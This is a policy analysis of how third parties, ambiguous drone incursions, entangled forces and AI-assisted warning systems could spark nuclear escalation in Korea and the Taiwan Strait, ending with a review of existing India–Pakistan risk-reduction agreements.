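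## The Korean peninsula: drones of uncertain origin and an automatic nuclear response

In October 2024, North Korea accused the South Korean military of flying drones over Pyongyang. Two South Korean courts have since found that then-President Yoon Suk Yeol was trying to provoke the North into attacking. The North made a similar accusation in January 2026, but the pilot turned out to be a graduate student. Neither incident led to fighting.

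Both could have been more dangerous, because each Korea has plans that favour acting quickly. A 2022 North Korean law provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command. South Korea has plans to destroy the North's missiles before they launch and, in a war, to strike its leaders.

### The drones over Pyongyang

On 11 October 2024, North Korea's foreign ministry said that drones had appeared over Pyongyang on 3, 9 and 10 October, and threatened to respond with force if it happened again, according to ABC News' *North Korea accuses South Korea of flying drones to its capital*. The drones had dropped leaflets mocking the country's leader, Kim Jong Un. *No South Korean military drone entered Pyongyang skies* (Arin Kim, 2024) reported that a South Korean military official first denied that the armed forces had sent drones, but said they did not yet know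 whether a civilian had. From then on, the military said only that it could not verify the North's claims.

North Korea put eight artillery brigades on standby and blew up roads and railways to South Korea. On 19 October it said that it had found a wrecked drone and would treat another violation by the South's military as a "declaration of war" (ABC News' *North Korea claims it discovered the remains of a South Korean drone*). Nine days later it published what it said was the drone's flight log. According to The Korea Times (2024), the log showed the drone taking off from Baengnyeong, a South Korean island, at 11:25 pm on 8 October. The drone dropped leaflets over central Pyongyang about two hours later, some near the defence ministry.

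Outsiders had to guess who was responsible. Open Nuclear Network's *Small yard high fence drone incursion over Pyongyang and risk of escalation* considered three possible culprits: the South Korean military, South Korean activists, or North Korea itself. The wreck looked like a South Korean military drone, and the leaflets insulted Kim so badly that his own officials were unlikely to have written them. This reasoning was sensible, but it left out a foreign government or group that might have copied the drone and the leaflets and forged the flight log.

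The North had correctly identified the country and organisation responsible. Special prosecutors indicted Yoon in November 2025. Their evidence included a memo from the phone of his military counterintelligence chief, Yeo In-hyung, with references to creating an unstable situation and to "Minimum security crisis, maximum Noah's flood", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Special Prosecutor Indicts Yoon on General Treason Charges*. The prosecutors said Yoon wanted a North Korean attack as a pretext for martial law, which he declared on 3 December 2024 and had to lift about six hours later.

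In June 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon and his former defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, to 30 years in prison each. On 4 December the Seoul High Court cut both sentences to 23 years. Shin and Lee report in *Court cuts Yoon’s sentence to 23 years in case over alleged plot* that the High Court agreed Yoon had tried to provoke the North, but found too little evidence that the flights had endangered South Korean lives. Yoon says the operation was a legitimate response to the rubbish-filled balloons North Korea had been sending south. The Straits Times reports in *South Korea court reduces Yoon’s jail sentence in North Korea drone case* that his lawyers plan to appeal to the Supreme Court, so the ruling is not yet final.

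In the broad sense, Yoon was a third party to the rivalry between North Korea and the United States, which would have had to defend South Korea. Nobody has shown that he wanted a nuclear war, and the phrase "minimum security crisis" suggests that the planners hoped the crisis would be small. Topychkanov asked who would want to provoke such a war. The case suggests that a leader who wants only a limited crisis, for domestic political reasons, could also provoke one if he is wrong about whether it will stay limited.

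### A student's flights over Kaesong

On 10 January 2026, North Korea said it had brought down a South Korean surveillance drone on 4 January and another in September 2025. According to an unusually precise report by its state news agency, KCNA (*KPA shoots down South Korean surveillance drone over DPRK airspace*), the January drone was meant to fly 156 km at about 50 km an hour, and its two cameras held about seven minutes of video each. The North said it was "easy to guess who is behind" the flights because the January drone had taken off by day from a front-line area closed to civilians and flown past South Korean radars.

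South Korea's defence ministry denied that its forces used such drones, and President Lee Jae Myung, Yoon's successor, ordered an investigation the same day. Police and military investigators traced four flights to a graduate student surnamed Oh and two people from a drone company. Two of the civilian suspects had reportedly worked in Yoon's presidential office (Asia News Network, *Former Yoon staffers linked to alleged North Korean drone intrusion*, 2026).

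The investigators also searched the offices of military intelligence and the National Intelligence Service, South Korea's spy agency. According to ThreatCluster's *South Korean Officials Referred to Prosecutors Over North Korea Drone Incursions*, a summary of press reports, an employee of the spy agency gave Oh about $2,200 and two army captains reviewed his footage. Lee told his cabinet on 6 April that the government had not approved the flights, and expressed regret to the North (AsiaOne's *South Korea's Lee expresses regret to North Korea over drone incursion*).

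| | October–November 2024 | September 2025–January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What flew | More than ten military drones, some carrying leaflets | Civilian drones with cameras, on four flights |
| Whom North Korea blamed | South Korea's military | South Korea's authorities |
| South Korea's first response | A denial, then neither confirmation nor denial | A denial of military involvement, and an investigation |
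| What South Korea later found | The president was responsible and meant to provoke the North (under appeal) | Civilians flew them, with help from a few officials |
| Court outcome | 23 years each for Yoon and his defence minister | Suspended sentences of six to eight months for the three civilians |

The count of drones in 2024 comes from the special prosecutors, as reported in JURIST's *South Korea prosecutors seek 30-year sentence for ex-president*. In the later case, the court convicted the three civilians of breaking aviation law and acquitted them of aiding the enemy, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Graduate student gets suspended sentence for flying drones into North Korea* (2026).

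In both cases North Korea could tell from the wreckage where a drone had come from, but not who had ordered the flight. South Korea's investigators could question suspects and search their homes, yet they took almost three months to find out how far officials were involved in the student's flights. Those flights are still hard to classify, because state employees helped with them but their government had not approved them. North Korea could not investigate in this way, and after what had happened in 2024 it had good reason to doubt a denial from Seoul.

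### The 2022 law and South Korea's three axes

North Korea's parliament passed its law on nuclear forces on 8 September 2022. If an attack by hostile forces endangers the nuclear command system, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance. The targets include the place where the provocation originated. A separate article allows nuclear use when an attack on the leadership or the nuclear command has begun or seems imminent, even if the attackers use only conventional weapons.

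The word "automatically" could mean that a computer would launch the missiles, or that officers hold standing orders to fire if they lose contact with Kim, whom the same law puts in sole charge of nuclear weapons. No public evidence shows that North Korea has built a machine to launch them. The law is probably meant to convince North Korea's enemies that killing Kim would not save them, which gives the regime a reason to make retaliation sound more certain than it is. Officers with standing orders could hesitate, as the Soviet officer did in 1983, or mistake a broken communications link for Kim's death.

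South Korea calls its own plans a three-axis system:

- **Kill Chain** would destroy North Korean missiles when a launch appeared imminent.
- **Korea Air and Missile Defense** would intercept those that got through.
- **Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation** would strike the North's leaders and command posts with conventional missiles and special forces after a North Korean attack.

South Korea built Kill Chain because a missile from Pyongyang can reach Seoul in about five minutes. An early defence ministry timetable allowed 30 minutes from detection to destruction: one to detect the missile, one to identify it, three to decide and 25 to strike. With three minutes to decide, South Korea would have no time to ask why North Korea was preparing its missiles.

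These plans are meant to give South Korea its own way to deter a nuclear-armed opponent, which it needs, but they also give North Korea a reason to fire early. On 1 October 2024, two days before the first reported drone flight, South Korea paraded the Hyunmoo-5, a very large missile designed to destroy underground bunkers. Kim responded by threatening to use nuclear weapons if the South violated the North's sovereignty by force.

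### How an ambiguous attack could set off both plans

The leaflets that fell near North Korea's defence ministry could have been explosives. From there, a crisis might develop as follows:

1. An armed drone explodes at a command building in Pyongyang, or an intruder cuts communications with missile units.
2. North Korean officers conclude that South Korea or the United States has attacked their nuclear command. They could fire at once, but first move missiles out of their shelters.
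3. South Korean satellites detect the movement. If the government in Seoul did not send the drone, it sees no reason for the movement except a planned attack.
4. South Korea prepares to destroy the missiles.
5. North Korea detects those preparations and judges that an attack on its leaders is imminent, which its law accepts as grounds for using nuclear weapons.

A South Korean government that had not sent the drones might not know what had provoked the North, so it would be more likely to misread the third step than a government that had sent them. In 2024, officials who did not know about Yoon's operation could have made the same mistake.

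Several people would have to judge badly for the crisis to get through all five steps. A small drone cannot destroy a deep bunker, and officers in Pyongyang could check whether their telephones still worked. A cyberattack that cut communications would come closer to meeting the law's condition, and it would leave no wreckage. But North Korea probably runs its nuclear communications on closed networks, which are hard for outsiders to enter.

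AI could also remove some of the evidence that the North relied on. North Korea says it brought down the 2025 and 2026 drones by electronic means and then read their flight records. A drone that steers by comparing its camera's view with a stored map does not need a satellite signal, which an enemy could jam, and its owner could program it to erase its records. If it reached its target or flew home, investigators would have only radar tracks to work from, and the North's radars do not always detect small, low-flying aircraft.

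### What AI the two Koreas have

Neither drone incident depended on AI. The drones flew routes that people had programmed in advance, and no public account of the trials describes software that chose targets.

South Korea has announced much more military AI than it is known to have deployed. A 2023 defence reform plan would start with AI for surveillance and move on to increasingly autonomous weapons, and a defence AI research centre opened in 2024. South Korea does have five military reconnaissance satellites, launched between December 2023 and November 2025 to watch the North. They make Kill Chain more credible than it was when SIPRI published its 2019 volume, though it is unclear how much of the image analysis is done by AI.

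In March 2025, North Korean state media said that Kim had watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI. That September he called AI for drones a priority. A successful demonstration in front of the leader is little evidence of how many such drones the army has or how well they would work in a war.

There is better evidence that North Korea uses AI in hacking. Microsoft and OpenAI reported in February 2024 that North Korean hackers had used language models to research foreign experts and draft deceptive emails. In 2025 the South Korean security company Genians found that hackers linked to the North had used ChatGPT to help forge a military identity card. In these cases the hackers used AI to help steal information, which is not evidence either way about whether the North uses AI in its nuclear command, but the same methods could help someone plant a false warning.

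### How the great powers could be drawn in

The United States has promised since 1953 to help defend South Korea and keeps about 28,500 troops there. South Korea commands its own forces in peacetime, but an American general would command the combined forces in a war. A South Korean government could therefore start or worsen a clash that an American general would have to fight.

On the other side, China's 1961 treaty with North Korea provides for military help if the North is attacked. Russia's treaty with the North, signed in June 2024, obliges each country to help the other "with all means in its possession" if an armed invasion puts either in a state of war. During the October 2024 crisis, a Russian deputy foreign minister said Russia would give North Korea military assistance under the treaty if it were attacked, according to 38 North's *North Korea’s Post-Parliament Tension Signaling*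 (2024). The treaty did not take effect until 4 December, the day after Yoon declared martial law.

All three treaties depend on who attacked whom, and Yoon's operation could have obscured this. If it had worked, North Korea would have fired first in public view, after a provocation that South Korea refused to admit. The United States would have seen an attack on its ally, while China and Russia might have seen a response to South Korean aggression. Each could have believed it was defending the victim. If the fighting then reached American bases or North Korea's nuclear sites, the United States could have found itself at war with a nuclear-armed state over an operation ordered in Seoul.

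None of the treaties makes this automatic, because each leaves a government some room to decide what help to send, and a leaflet drop falls well short of an invasion. Allies can also restrain one another. After North Korea shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong in 2010, South Korea planned a retaliation that Robert Gates, then the US defence secretary, considered disproportionate. He recalls in his memoir *Duty* that American leaders spent days on the telephone with their South Korean counterparts, who settled for returning artillery fire. He also writes that there was evidence China was urging the North to calm down. These efforts at restraint worked partly because everyone knew North Korea had shelled the island.

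### Why neither incident escalated

The drones killed nobody, and North Korea could respond to their leaflets and cameras with threats and demolished roads, which did it little harm. Limiting itself to such a response would have been much harder if an explosion had killed senior officers.

North Korea also left itself room to avoid escalating. Analysts at 38 North and CSIS, an American research organisation, pointed out that its October 2024 warnings applied only if more drones came. Putting artillery on standby was also milder than the "wartime state" it had declared for its front-line units in 2015. Open Nuclear Network adds that Kim knew he was likely to lose a major war and had sent some of his best troops to help Russia against Ukraine.

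The special prosecutors' account makes this restraint look even stronger, because they say the flights continued into November, after North Korea had threatened to treat another violation as a declaration of war. North Korea either missed the later drones or decided not to carry out its threat. In either case, a president who commanded an army spent weeks trying to provoke a nuclear-armed state and failed, which counts against the idea that any third party with a few drones could easily start a war.

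The lack of retaliation does not show that the risk was negligible. If each of ten flights had an independent one-in-ten chance of provoking retaliation (an invented figure), there would still be about a 35 per cent chance that none of them did. Moreover, Yoon used leaflets, and someone who cared less about the consequences could have used explosives.

In 2026 the South Korean government did more to help. It denied involvement, investigated its own officials and expressed regret. Kim Yo Jong, Kim Jong Un's sister and a senior official, called an early expression of regret "sensible", according to Arab News' *Kim Jong Un’s sister says South Korea’s drone regret ‘sensible’* (2026), though she threatened retaliation if the flights resumed.

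She also said that North Korea did not care whether an individual or an organisation had flown the drones (The Peninsula). This made the January crisis easier to settle, because South Korea could promise to stop the flights before anyone had proved who was behind them. But if North Korea holds the South responsible for every drone that crosses the border, a private citizen or an outsider launching from South Korean soil can start another crisis between the two countries. Identifying the culprit would then help only if North Korea were willing to excuse the South on that basis.

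## The Taiwan Strait: allies, dual-capable missiles and Chinese early warning

A clash started by Taiwan, Japan or another American partner could bring the United States and China into a war that neither had planned. American attacks on China's conventional missiles might then damage some of its nuclear forces, and Chinese leaders might think the damage was intentional. China is also building the warning system it would need for launch on warning. In these conditions, an outsider could deceive either government more easily than in peacetime.

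Outsiders know a fair amount about China's new satellites, radars and silos, but very little about the software behind them. James Johnson's "flash war", a widely retold account of AI causing a nuclear war over Taiwan, is a short piece of fiction.

### Allies and deceivers

Taiwan is the most obvious third party to the rivalry between China and the United States, though it would also be a combatant in a war between them. Its coast guard might sink a Chinese vessel, or its government might take a political step that Beijing had said it would not accept. Japan and the Philippines both have defence treaties with the United States, and either could draw it into a conflict by clashing with China at sea.

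An ally can trigger nuclear escalation between the United States and China without deceiving anyone. If an ally's ship fired, Beijing would know whose it was but might wrongly assume that Washington had given the order. The United States can reduce that danger by telling Beijing what it did not approve, and by refusing to support an ally that goes too far. Once a war has begun, allies may also press Washington to rely more heavily on its nuclear weapons, as a study described in Air & Space Forces Magazine predicts Japan and South Korea would do in a war with China.

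Restraining allies does not help if an outsider has deceived both sides. Johnson's *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021) gives the example of a false-flag cyberattack on a state's nuclear command system. Only an investigation, or a denial the victim believes, could then clear the rival of blame.

Russia and North Korea could gain from a crisis that kept the United States busy in the Taiwan Strait. That gives them a possible motive for deception, but it is not evidence of a plan. Both also border China and would suffer from a nuclear war there. Russia has a link to China's early-warning system as well. According to Baev (2026), President Vladimir Putin said in 2019 that Russia would support China in this area. If China relied on Russian data, Russia could in principle mislead it, as a patron could mislead Pakistan. China's own satellites and radars make that less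 likely every year.

### How a conventional attack could threaten nuclear forces

Strategists call links between nuclear and conventional forces "entanglement." The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace lists several forms, all of which apply to China: missiles that can carry either kind of warhead, nuclear and conventional forces that share support structures, and non-nuclear threats to nuclear weapons and their command systems.

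The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge explained the danger in her 2021 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *The U.S.-China Nuclear Relationship*, which the table follows.

| American target | Why attack it in a conventional war | Effect on China's nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|
| DF-21 missile brigades | Some of them fire conventional missiles | Nuclear brigades belong to the same bases and may share roads, depots and communications |
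| DF-26 launchers | They can hit American bases as far away as Guam | Crews can reportedly switch quickly between conventional and nuclear versions |
| Very low frequency radio transmitters | They direct China's attack submarines | Leaders also lose contact with submarines that carry nuclear missiles |
| Attack submarines | They threaten American ships | The missile submarines lose their escorts |
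| Radars and air defences | They protect the missiles China would use against Taiwan | The gaps would also let American aircraft reach nuclear forces |

Talmadge doubts that any one of these losses would necessarily alarm Beijing. China also keeps long-range nuclear missiles in its far west, away from the fighting. But if several losses happened at once, Chinese leaders might conclude that the United States was trying to disarm them. They would also have poor information about their own forces, because American commanders try to blind an enemy early in a war. China might then destroy an American air base with a nuclear weapon, or explode one over the sea as a warning.

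She calls this her own deduction and notes that Chinese experts often say China would not bargain with nuclear weapons in this way. She judged the risk of Chinese nuclear use very low in absolute terms but rising. The earlier *Would China Go Nuclear?* (Talmadge 2017) makes the same case at greater length.

James Acton (2018), a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, points out in *Escalation through Entanglement* that non-nuclear weapons can increasingly reach command equipment in space or far from the fighting. A satellite that guides conventional operations may also serve nuclear forces. An enemy who destroys it to disrupt conventional operations may appear to be preparing a nuclear attack, a mistake Acton calls "misinterpreted warning".

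Both arguments hold without a third party, but a third party is more dangerous in the situations they describe. A government that already suspects a disarming campaign will probably blame its enemy if a satellite fails or a submarine stops communicating, whoever or whatever caused it.

### The precedent of 1969

Talmadge supports her argument with the 1969 border conflict between China and the Soviet Union. In March of that year, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet guards, and the fighting spread faster than Beijing had expected. Moscow made thinly veiled nuclear threats, which Chinese leaders dismissed at first. They became seriously alarmed when they learned that Soviet officials had privately discussed nuclear attack plans with other countries.

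Chinese leaders believed on three occasions that an attack was imminent. They suspected that a plane bringing Soviet negotiators to Beijing was carrying nuclear weapons. China put its nuclear forces on alert, which was dangerous in itself because its liquid-fuelled missiles were prone to accidents. Archives later showed that Moscow had never meant to carry out its threat.

News of what Moscow had told other governments frightened Beijing more than the threats had. A third party could try to cause similar alarm today by forging the record of a private conversation between Washington and an ally. The episode is also mildly reassuring, because China did not fire and eventually agreed to talks.

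### Talmadge's and Acton's critics

Some critics think the danger is much smaller. Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018), a reply to Talmadge, objects that she assumes the United States would immediately begin a full-scale air and missile assault on military targets. Its author had earlier put the odds of an American–Chinese nuclear exchange "somewhere between nil and zero". The objection is fair, because most of the dangers in the table would disappear if American forces stayed away from the Chinese mainland, though the navies would still hunt each other's submarines.

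The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* notes that states have used and attacked dual-capable weapons without causing a nuclear war. It also suggests that entanglement can deter attacks, because an attacker may consider such targets too risky. India's use of the BrahMos in May 2025 fits the first point. But Talmadge's argument depends on an attack on many parts of a nuclear force at once, which India did not attempt.

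Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel spoke to 24 members of China's nuclear strategy community, who thought a conventional war with the United States was very unlikely to turn nuclear, according to The World (2019). They believed neither side would use nuclear weapons first because any use would quickly lead to mass destruction. American experts worry more about accidental escalation but are more confident that a nuclear war could stay limited. In *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), Cunningham and Fravel warn that China may therefore overlook the early signs of escalation, while the United States may think it can control a small nuclear exchange.

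### China's move towards launch on warning

The Pentagon calls launch on warning by China "early warning counterstrike". According to its report of 23 December 2025, quoted in *World's Fastest Nuclear Force Ramp-Up* (Erickson 2025), China launched two more early-warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025. Its satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and a command centre receives the alert within three to four minutes. Large radars then check the alert and add detail.

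By these figures, China has much more time than India or Pakistan. Suppose a missile from the American mainland takes 30 minutes to arrive and the alert comes after four. If officers then need five minutes to assess it and inform the leadership, as in the American procedure Bruce Blair described, 21 minutes remain to decide, send the order and launch. For a submarine's missile with a flight of 10 to 15 minutes, one to six minutes would remain.

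Using two kinds of sensor also protects against false alarms. If a satellite and a radar each gave a false alarm on one day in a thousand (an invented figure), independently of each other, both would do so on the same day about once in 2,700 years. An intruder could defeat this protection by corrupting the network that brings the two reports together.

There is good evidence that China can launch missiles quickly, but less evidence that it has decided to launch on warning. In December 2024 it fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, which the Pentagon considers practice for a counterstrike. The Pentagon thinks more than 100 silos hold missiles, while SIPRI says China had loaded hundreds of silos by January 2026. But Kristensen et al. (2026) estimate that only about 34 Chinese warheads might be on missiles, with "considerable uncertainty". Either China has more warheads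 on missiles than they estimate, or it would have to install more in a crisis.

Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, thought China more likely to adopt launch on warning temporarily in a crisis than to maintain it every day. This would be safer in peacetime, but it could alarm the United States, which might see warheads moving to silos just as tension rose. Acton also notes that the satellites used to detect nuclear missiles may be China's best means of detecting American long-range conventional gliders, which gives the United States a reason to destroy those satellites. If China relied on them to launch in time, it might then feel it had to fire before it lost its missiles.

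The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* reports that a recent Chinese white paper fell short of confirming the policy. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) finds growing Chinese interest in early warning counterstrike and in tactical nuclear weapons, but no change in the no-first-use pledge.

Long-range missile tests add another ambiguity. China fired a missile about 11,000 km into the Pacific in September 2024 and told only selected states beforehand. Perry World House records another Pacific test in July 2026. The Pentagon says China's armed forces regard such launches as a way to send a message during a crisis. If China launched one in a crisis, American officers would have to establish within minutes that the missile was heading for empty ocean.

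### What outsiders know about the software

Chinese technical papers on early warning mention AI, although the warning passages that Erickson quotes do not. SIPRI's East Asian volume found that the papers' authors worry most about missing a real attack. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* reports that Chinese researchers know about the danger of false alarms. It also reports that the director of a Rocket Force research office won praise for removing security measures that slowed command procedures, which suggests a preference for speed.

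Satellites and radars produce a great deal of warning data, so China will probably use machine learning to sort it. There is much less basis for inferring that software will recommend a launch. China's leaders may also doubt the people who run the warning system. They removed at least eight Rocket Force generals between July 2023 and August 2024, and the Pentagon thinks the removals may have raised questions about readiness. Leaders who distrust their officers might want more automation, or might distrust the officers' computers as well.

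### Submarines that can stay near home

SIPRI's final report of 2020 suggested that autonomous vehicles could watch the narrow passages through which submarines must travel. China's submarines have since come to need these passages less, because their missiles have a longer range. The older JL-2 had a range of about 7,200 km, so a submarine had to sail north and east of Hawaii for its missiles to reach the American east coast. The newer JL-3 has a range of about 10,000 km. The Pentagon's 2024 report, also quoted by Erickson, says this range lets submarines threaten the continental United States from waters near China, and that China probably prefers to keep them in the South China Sea or the Bohai Gulf.

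Vehicles waiting in distant straits would miss a submarine that stayed in waters near China. The American navy would have to search those waters, where Chinese aircraft and ships could protect the submarines. China, by contrast, would have to search the open ocean, where American missile submarines can hide.

AI may help either navy pick out a submarine's sound, but there is only indirect evidence of how much it already does. It could greatly affect a crisis even if it does not work well. If Beijing believed that American software could track its submarines, and then lost contact with one after an accident or a hacker's attack on the radio transmitters, it could conclude that the Americans had sunk the submarine.

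### Johnson's flash war, step by step

*AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (Johnson, July 2022) describes an imagined nuclear war that begins with a collision off Taiwan. In the scenario, an American computer recommends using nuclear weapons 85 minutes after the collision. The table gives the scenario's timeline and an assessment of how much of each step exists.

| Time | What happens | Status |
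|---|---|---|
| Beforehand | Both governments rush untested AI advisers into service | Plausible extension of existing decision-support systems |
| 06:30 | A Taiwanese patrol boat sinks an uncrewed Chinese vessel | Plausible extension; a collision needs no AI |
| By 06:50 | Bots, deepfakes and false-flag operations overwhelm Beijing | Documented tools; the speed is invention |
| 07:15 | Hackers enter American and Taiwanese networks; Chinese supply systems start automatically; nuclear launchers move | Intrusions and mobile launchers are documented; the automatic start is a plausible extension |
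| 07:20 | The American system recommends a show of force | Plausible extension |
| 07:25 | The White House approves a flight by an autonomous strategic bomber | Invention |
| 07:35–07:40 | The Chinese system notices more American military messages and predicts an attack | Plausible extension; counting messages is much easier than explaining them |
| 07:45 | It recommends conventional strikes, including on Guam | Documented weapons; the advice is a plausible extension |
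| 07:50 | Chinese leaders approve | Invention |
| 07:55 | The American system recommends a limited nuclear strike, and an exchange follows | Invention |

Most of the equipment in Johnson's scenario exists or might soon. The invented parts are mainly human decisions. Leaders on both sides accept a machine's advice within about five minutes, and nobody calls the other capital. India's leaders, by contrast, took 15 days to order their first strike in the May 2025 conflict with Pakistan. Johnson also says the American AI adviser supports non-lethal work such as logistics and energy management, but he does not explain why anyone would ask it about nuclear weapons.

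AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues against scenarios like this, saying that nobody has data from nuclear wars to train such a system and that nuclear use will always be a political decision. It also cites the 2024 US–China statement and an American law that calls for a human in the loop. But neither would have prevented the war in Johnson's story, because people authorise the attacks themselves, but do so too quickly and with too much trust in the software.

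Taiwan's patrol boat is a third party in the broad sense. Whoever ran the false-flag operations might be one in the strict sense, but Johnson never identifies them. His story therefore shows how deception could speed up a war, not who would want to use it that way or how they would escape detection.

The details have also changed with each retelling. *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) moves the war from 2025 to 2030 but keeps the timetable. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Johnson, 2025) sets Taiwan's AI against China's in a crisis lasting up to 48 hours, which would give diplomats far more time. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and this version does not explain how the United States enters the exchange. Johnson acknowledges that such scenarios are not predictions, cannot be proven false, and can seem contrived.

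His other Taiwan scenario, "Operation Island Freedom", is closer to Talmadge's argument. In the 2024 version, Chinese drones that have lost contact with their commanders cripple an American aircraft carrier. An American bomber then attacks the naval base on Hainan that houses China's missile submarines. Beijing thinks the United States is trying to destroy its nuclear deterrent, attacks American bases in Japan and Guam, and explodes a nuclear weapon high above the sea near Hawaii. A war game by the Center for a New American Security, which Johnson cites, is better evidence than either story. The players crossed limits that the other side had not known about, although a game cannot show how often real leaders would do the same.

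### A second war in Korea

A war over Taiwan might tempt North Korea to attack while American forces were busy. China seems to have considered such opportunism. The Pentagon believes that China's armed forces want to be able, by 2027, to stop a war from spreading and to dissuade other states from exploiting it.

During a war over Taiwan, a second war involving North Korea could confuse Washington and Beijing even if North Korea did not intend to deceive them. If North Korea fired at an American base in Japan, the United States would prepare to destroy its missiles and intercept any that followed. Talmadge explains that American forces meant for North Korea, including regional missile defences, already look threatening to China. With a war over Taiwan under way, Beijing would have even less reason to believe that these preparations concerned only North Korea.

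Geography would make the problem worse because North Korea borders China, so an American missile heading there could look for part of its flight like one aimed at northeastern China. If China's nuclear forces were set to launch on warning, China would have to decide whether to launch before it could tell where the missile was going. The United States could warn Beijing beforehand, but China might suspect a trick or pass the warning to Pyongyang.

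Russia could cause similar confusion without firing. On 29–30 November 2024, Chinese H-6N bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons, joined two Russian Tu-95s on a patrol over the seas around Japan. China had never before sent nuclear-capable bombers on a joint patrol with Russia. If the two countries flew such a patrol during a Taiwan crisis, American officers would have to judge whether Russia was showing support for China or joining the war.

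### Why Washington and Beijing might be harder to fool

The United States and China have more satellites, radars and investigators than India, Pakistan or North Korea. Either could usually locate the launch site of a land-based missile and compare a forged video with its own images of the place. Both have forces large enough to survive many kinds of mistake. An outsider would also take an enormous risk, because two of the world's strongest intelligence services would be looking for it.

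China and the United States also have a great deal to lose. China's political leadership keeps tight central control of nuclear weapons, which makes an unauthorised launch by a frightened officer unlikely. Talmadge also sees little danger of a sudden Chinese nuclear attack, because it would bring devastating retaliation from the much larger US arsenal.

This reply is strong for a crisis that begins in peacetime with a single strange event. It is weaker once fighting has started, because the satellites, radars and communications that could expose a deception are among the first things each side would want to destroy. An American investigation would also do little good if Beijing did not believe its findings. In 1969 China had strong reasons to avoid a nuclear war with a far more powerful opponent, yet Talmadge thinks it appears to have considered using its nuclear weapons.

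## Agreements and proposals for crises with more than two parties

No agreement in either region sets out what two rivals should do if they suspect that an outsider has provoked them. India and Pakistan have four nuclear agreements and a military hotline. China and India have rules for their border but none for their nuclear weapons. North Korea stopped answering South Korea's calls in April 2023.

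The proposals most likely to help against a third party would let a government confirm who sent a message or check whether its rival's denial is true. Diplomats have paid more attention to pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, but these pledges would do little to protect against a forgery that deceives the humans in charge.

### India and Pakistan

| Measure | What it does | If a third party triggers the crisis |
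|---|---|---|
| Agreement on nuclear facilities, 1988 | Bans attacks on each other's nuclear facilities; the two states exchange lists of them every 1 January | Forbids helping an outsider attack a facility, but gives no way to establish who did it |
| Hotline between the directors of military operations | Lets senior officers talk directly | Can carry a denial or a ceasefire offer, if the other side answers and believes it |
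| Hotline between the foreign secretaries, 2004 | Does the same for the two countries' top diplomats | Could expose a forged message |
| Missile-test notices, 2005 | Give at least three days' warning of ballistic missile tests | Help only to recognise a planned test |
| Nuclear accident agreement, 2007 | Each state reports accidents with its own nuclear weapons | Creates no duty to report on a weapon that neither state controls |

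The 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan has the best record of compliance. The Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, calls it the only instrument that the two countries have always implemented. According to *India, Pak exchange list of nuke sites*, they exchanged lists of nuclear sites for the 35th year running in January 2026. This was less than eight months after they fired missiles at each other.

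The agreement also covers attacks through proxies. The text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988) forbids "encouraging or participating in, directly or indirectly" an attack on a nuclear facility. Pakistan would therefore break the agreement by arming militants to attack an Indian reactor. India would still have to prove the connection, and the agreement has no procedure for that. The Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024) notes that the agreement does not define "attack", so the two governments could disagree about whether a cyberattack counts.

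The missile test notices that India and Pakistan agreed to exchange in 2005 do not cover cruise missiles. Pakistan had tested its first cruise missile less than two months before the signing, and a Pakistani diplomat said both sides had reservations about a wider agreement, according to Arms Control Today's *India, Pakistan Sign Missile Notification Pact*. The Stimson Center argues that notice of cruise missile tests would have helped Pakistan prepare for the missile that India fired by accident in 2022. This is doubtful because India said the launch happened during maintenance, so India would have had no test to announce.

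The *Agreement on Pre-Notification of Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires the notice to give a five-day period in which the test will take place. It also requires test sites to be at least 40 km from the border and forbids flight paths that cross it. Radar operators who see a missile heading for the border therefore know that it is not following the rules for a test, but not whether it is an attack, a malfunction or sabotage.

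The 2007 agreement between India and Pakistan deals with a different kind of misunderstanding. In *Cooperative Measures to Support the Indo-Pak Agreement*, Mishra and Ahmed (2014) consider the danger that one side's weapon explodes by accident and is mistaken for an attack by the other. If a bomb of unknown origin exploded in an Indian port, Pakistan would have no accident of its own to report, but the agreement would still allow India to request urgent information through the hotlines.

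Another clause could hinder an investigation. India's Ministry of External Affairs' *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons* bars each side from passing on what it learns without the other's consent, except for reasons of environment, public health or safety. India might therefore need Pakistan's permission before showing Pakistani data to American scientists who could help identify the bomb. In 2017 the two governments extended the agreement to 2022, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (2017). The Stimson Center still counted it among existing measures in 2024.

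The hotlines are more flexible because officials can discuss anything on them. In August 2005 the two governments decided to upgrade the military line and have the foreign secretaries' line working by September, according to Rediff's *Indo-Pak to notify before missile tests* (2005). The Stimson Center reports that the foreign secretaries have never used their line in a crisis, and that India missed an opportunity to use it in 2022. The military hotline helped end the fighting of May 2025.

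The hotlines are more useful after a missile attack, when leaders are deciding how to retaliate, than while the missile is in the air. According to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI report by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds in May 2025 to judge whether an incoming BrahMos missile carried a nuclear warhead. That is too little time to place a call, get an answer and assess it.

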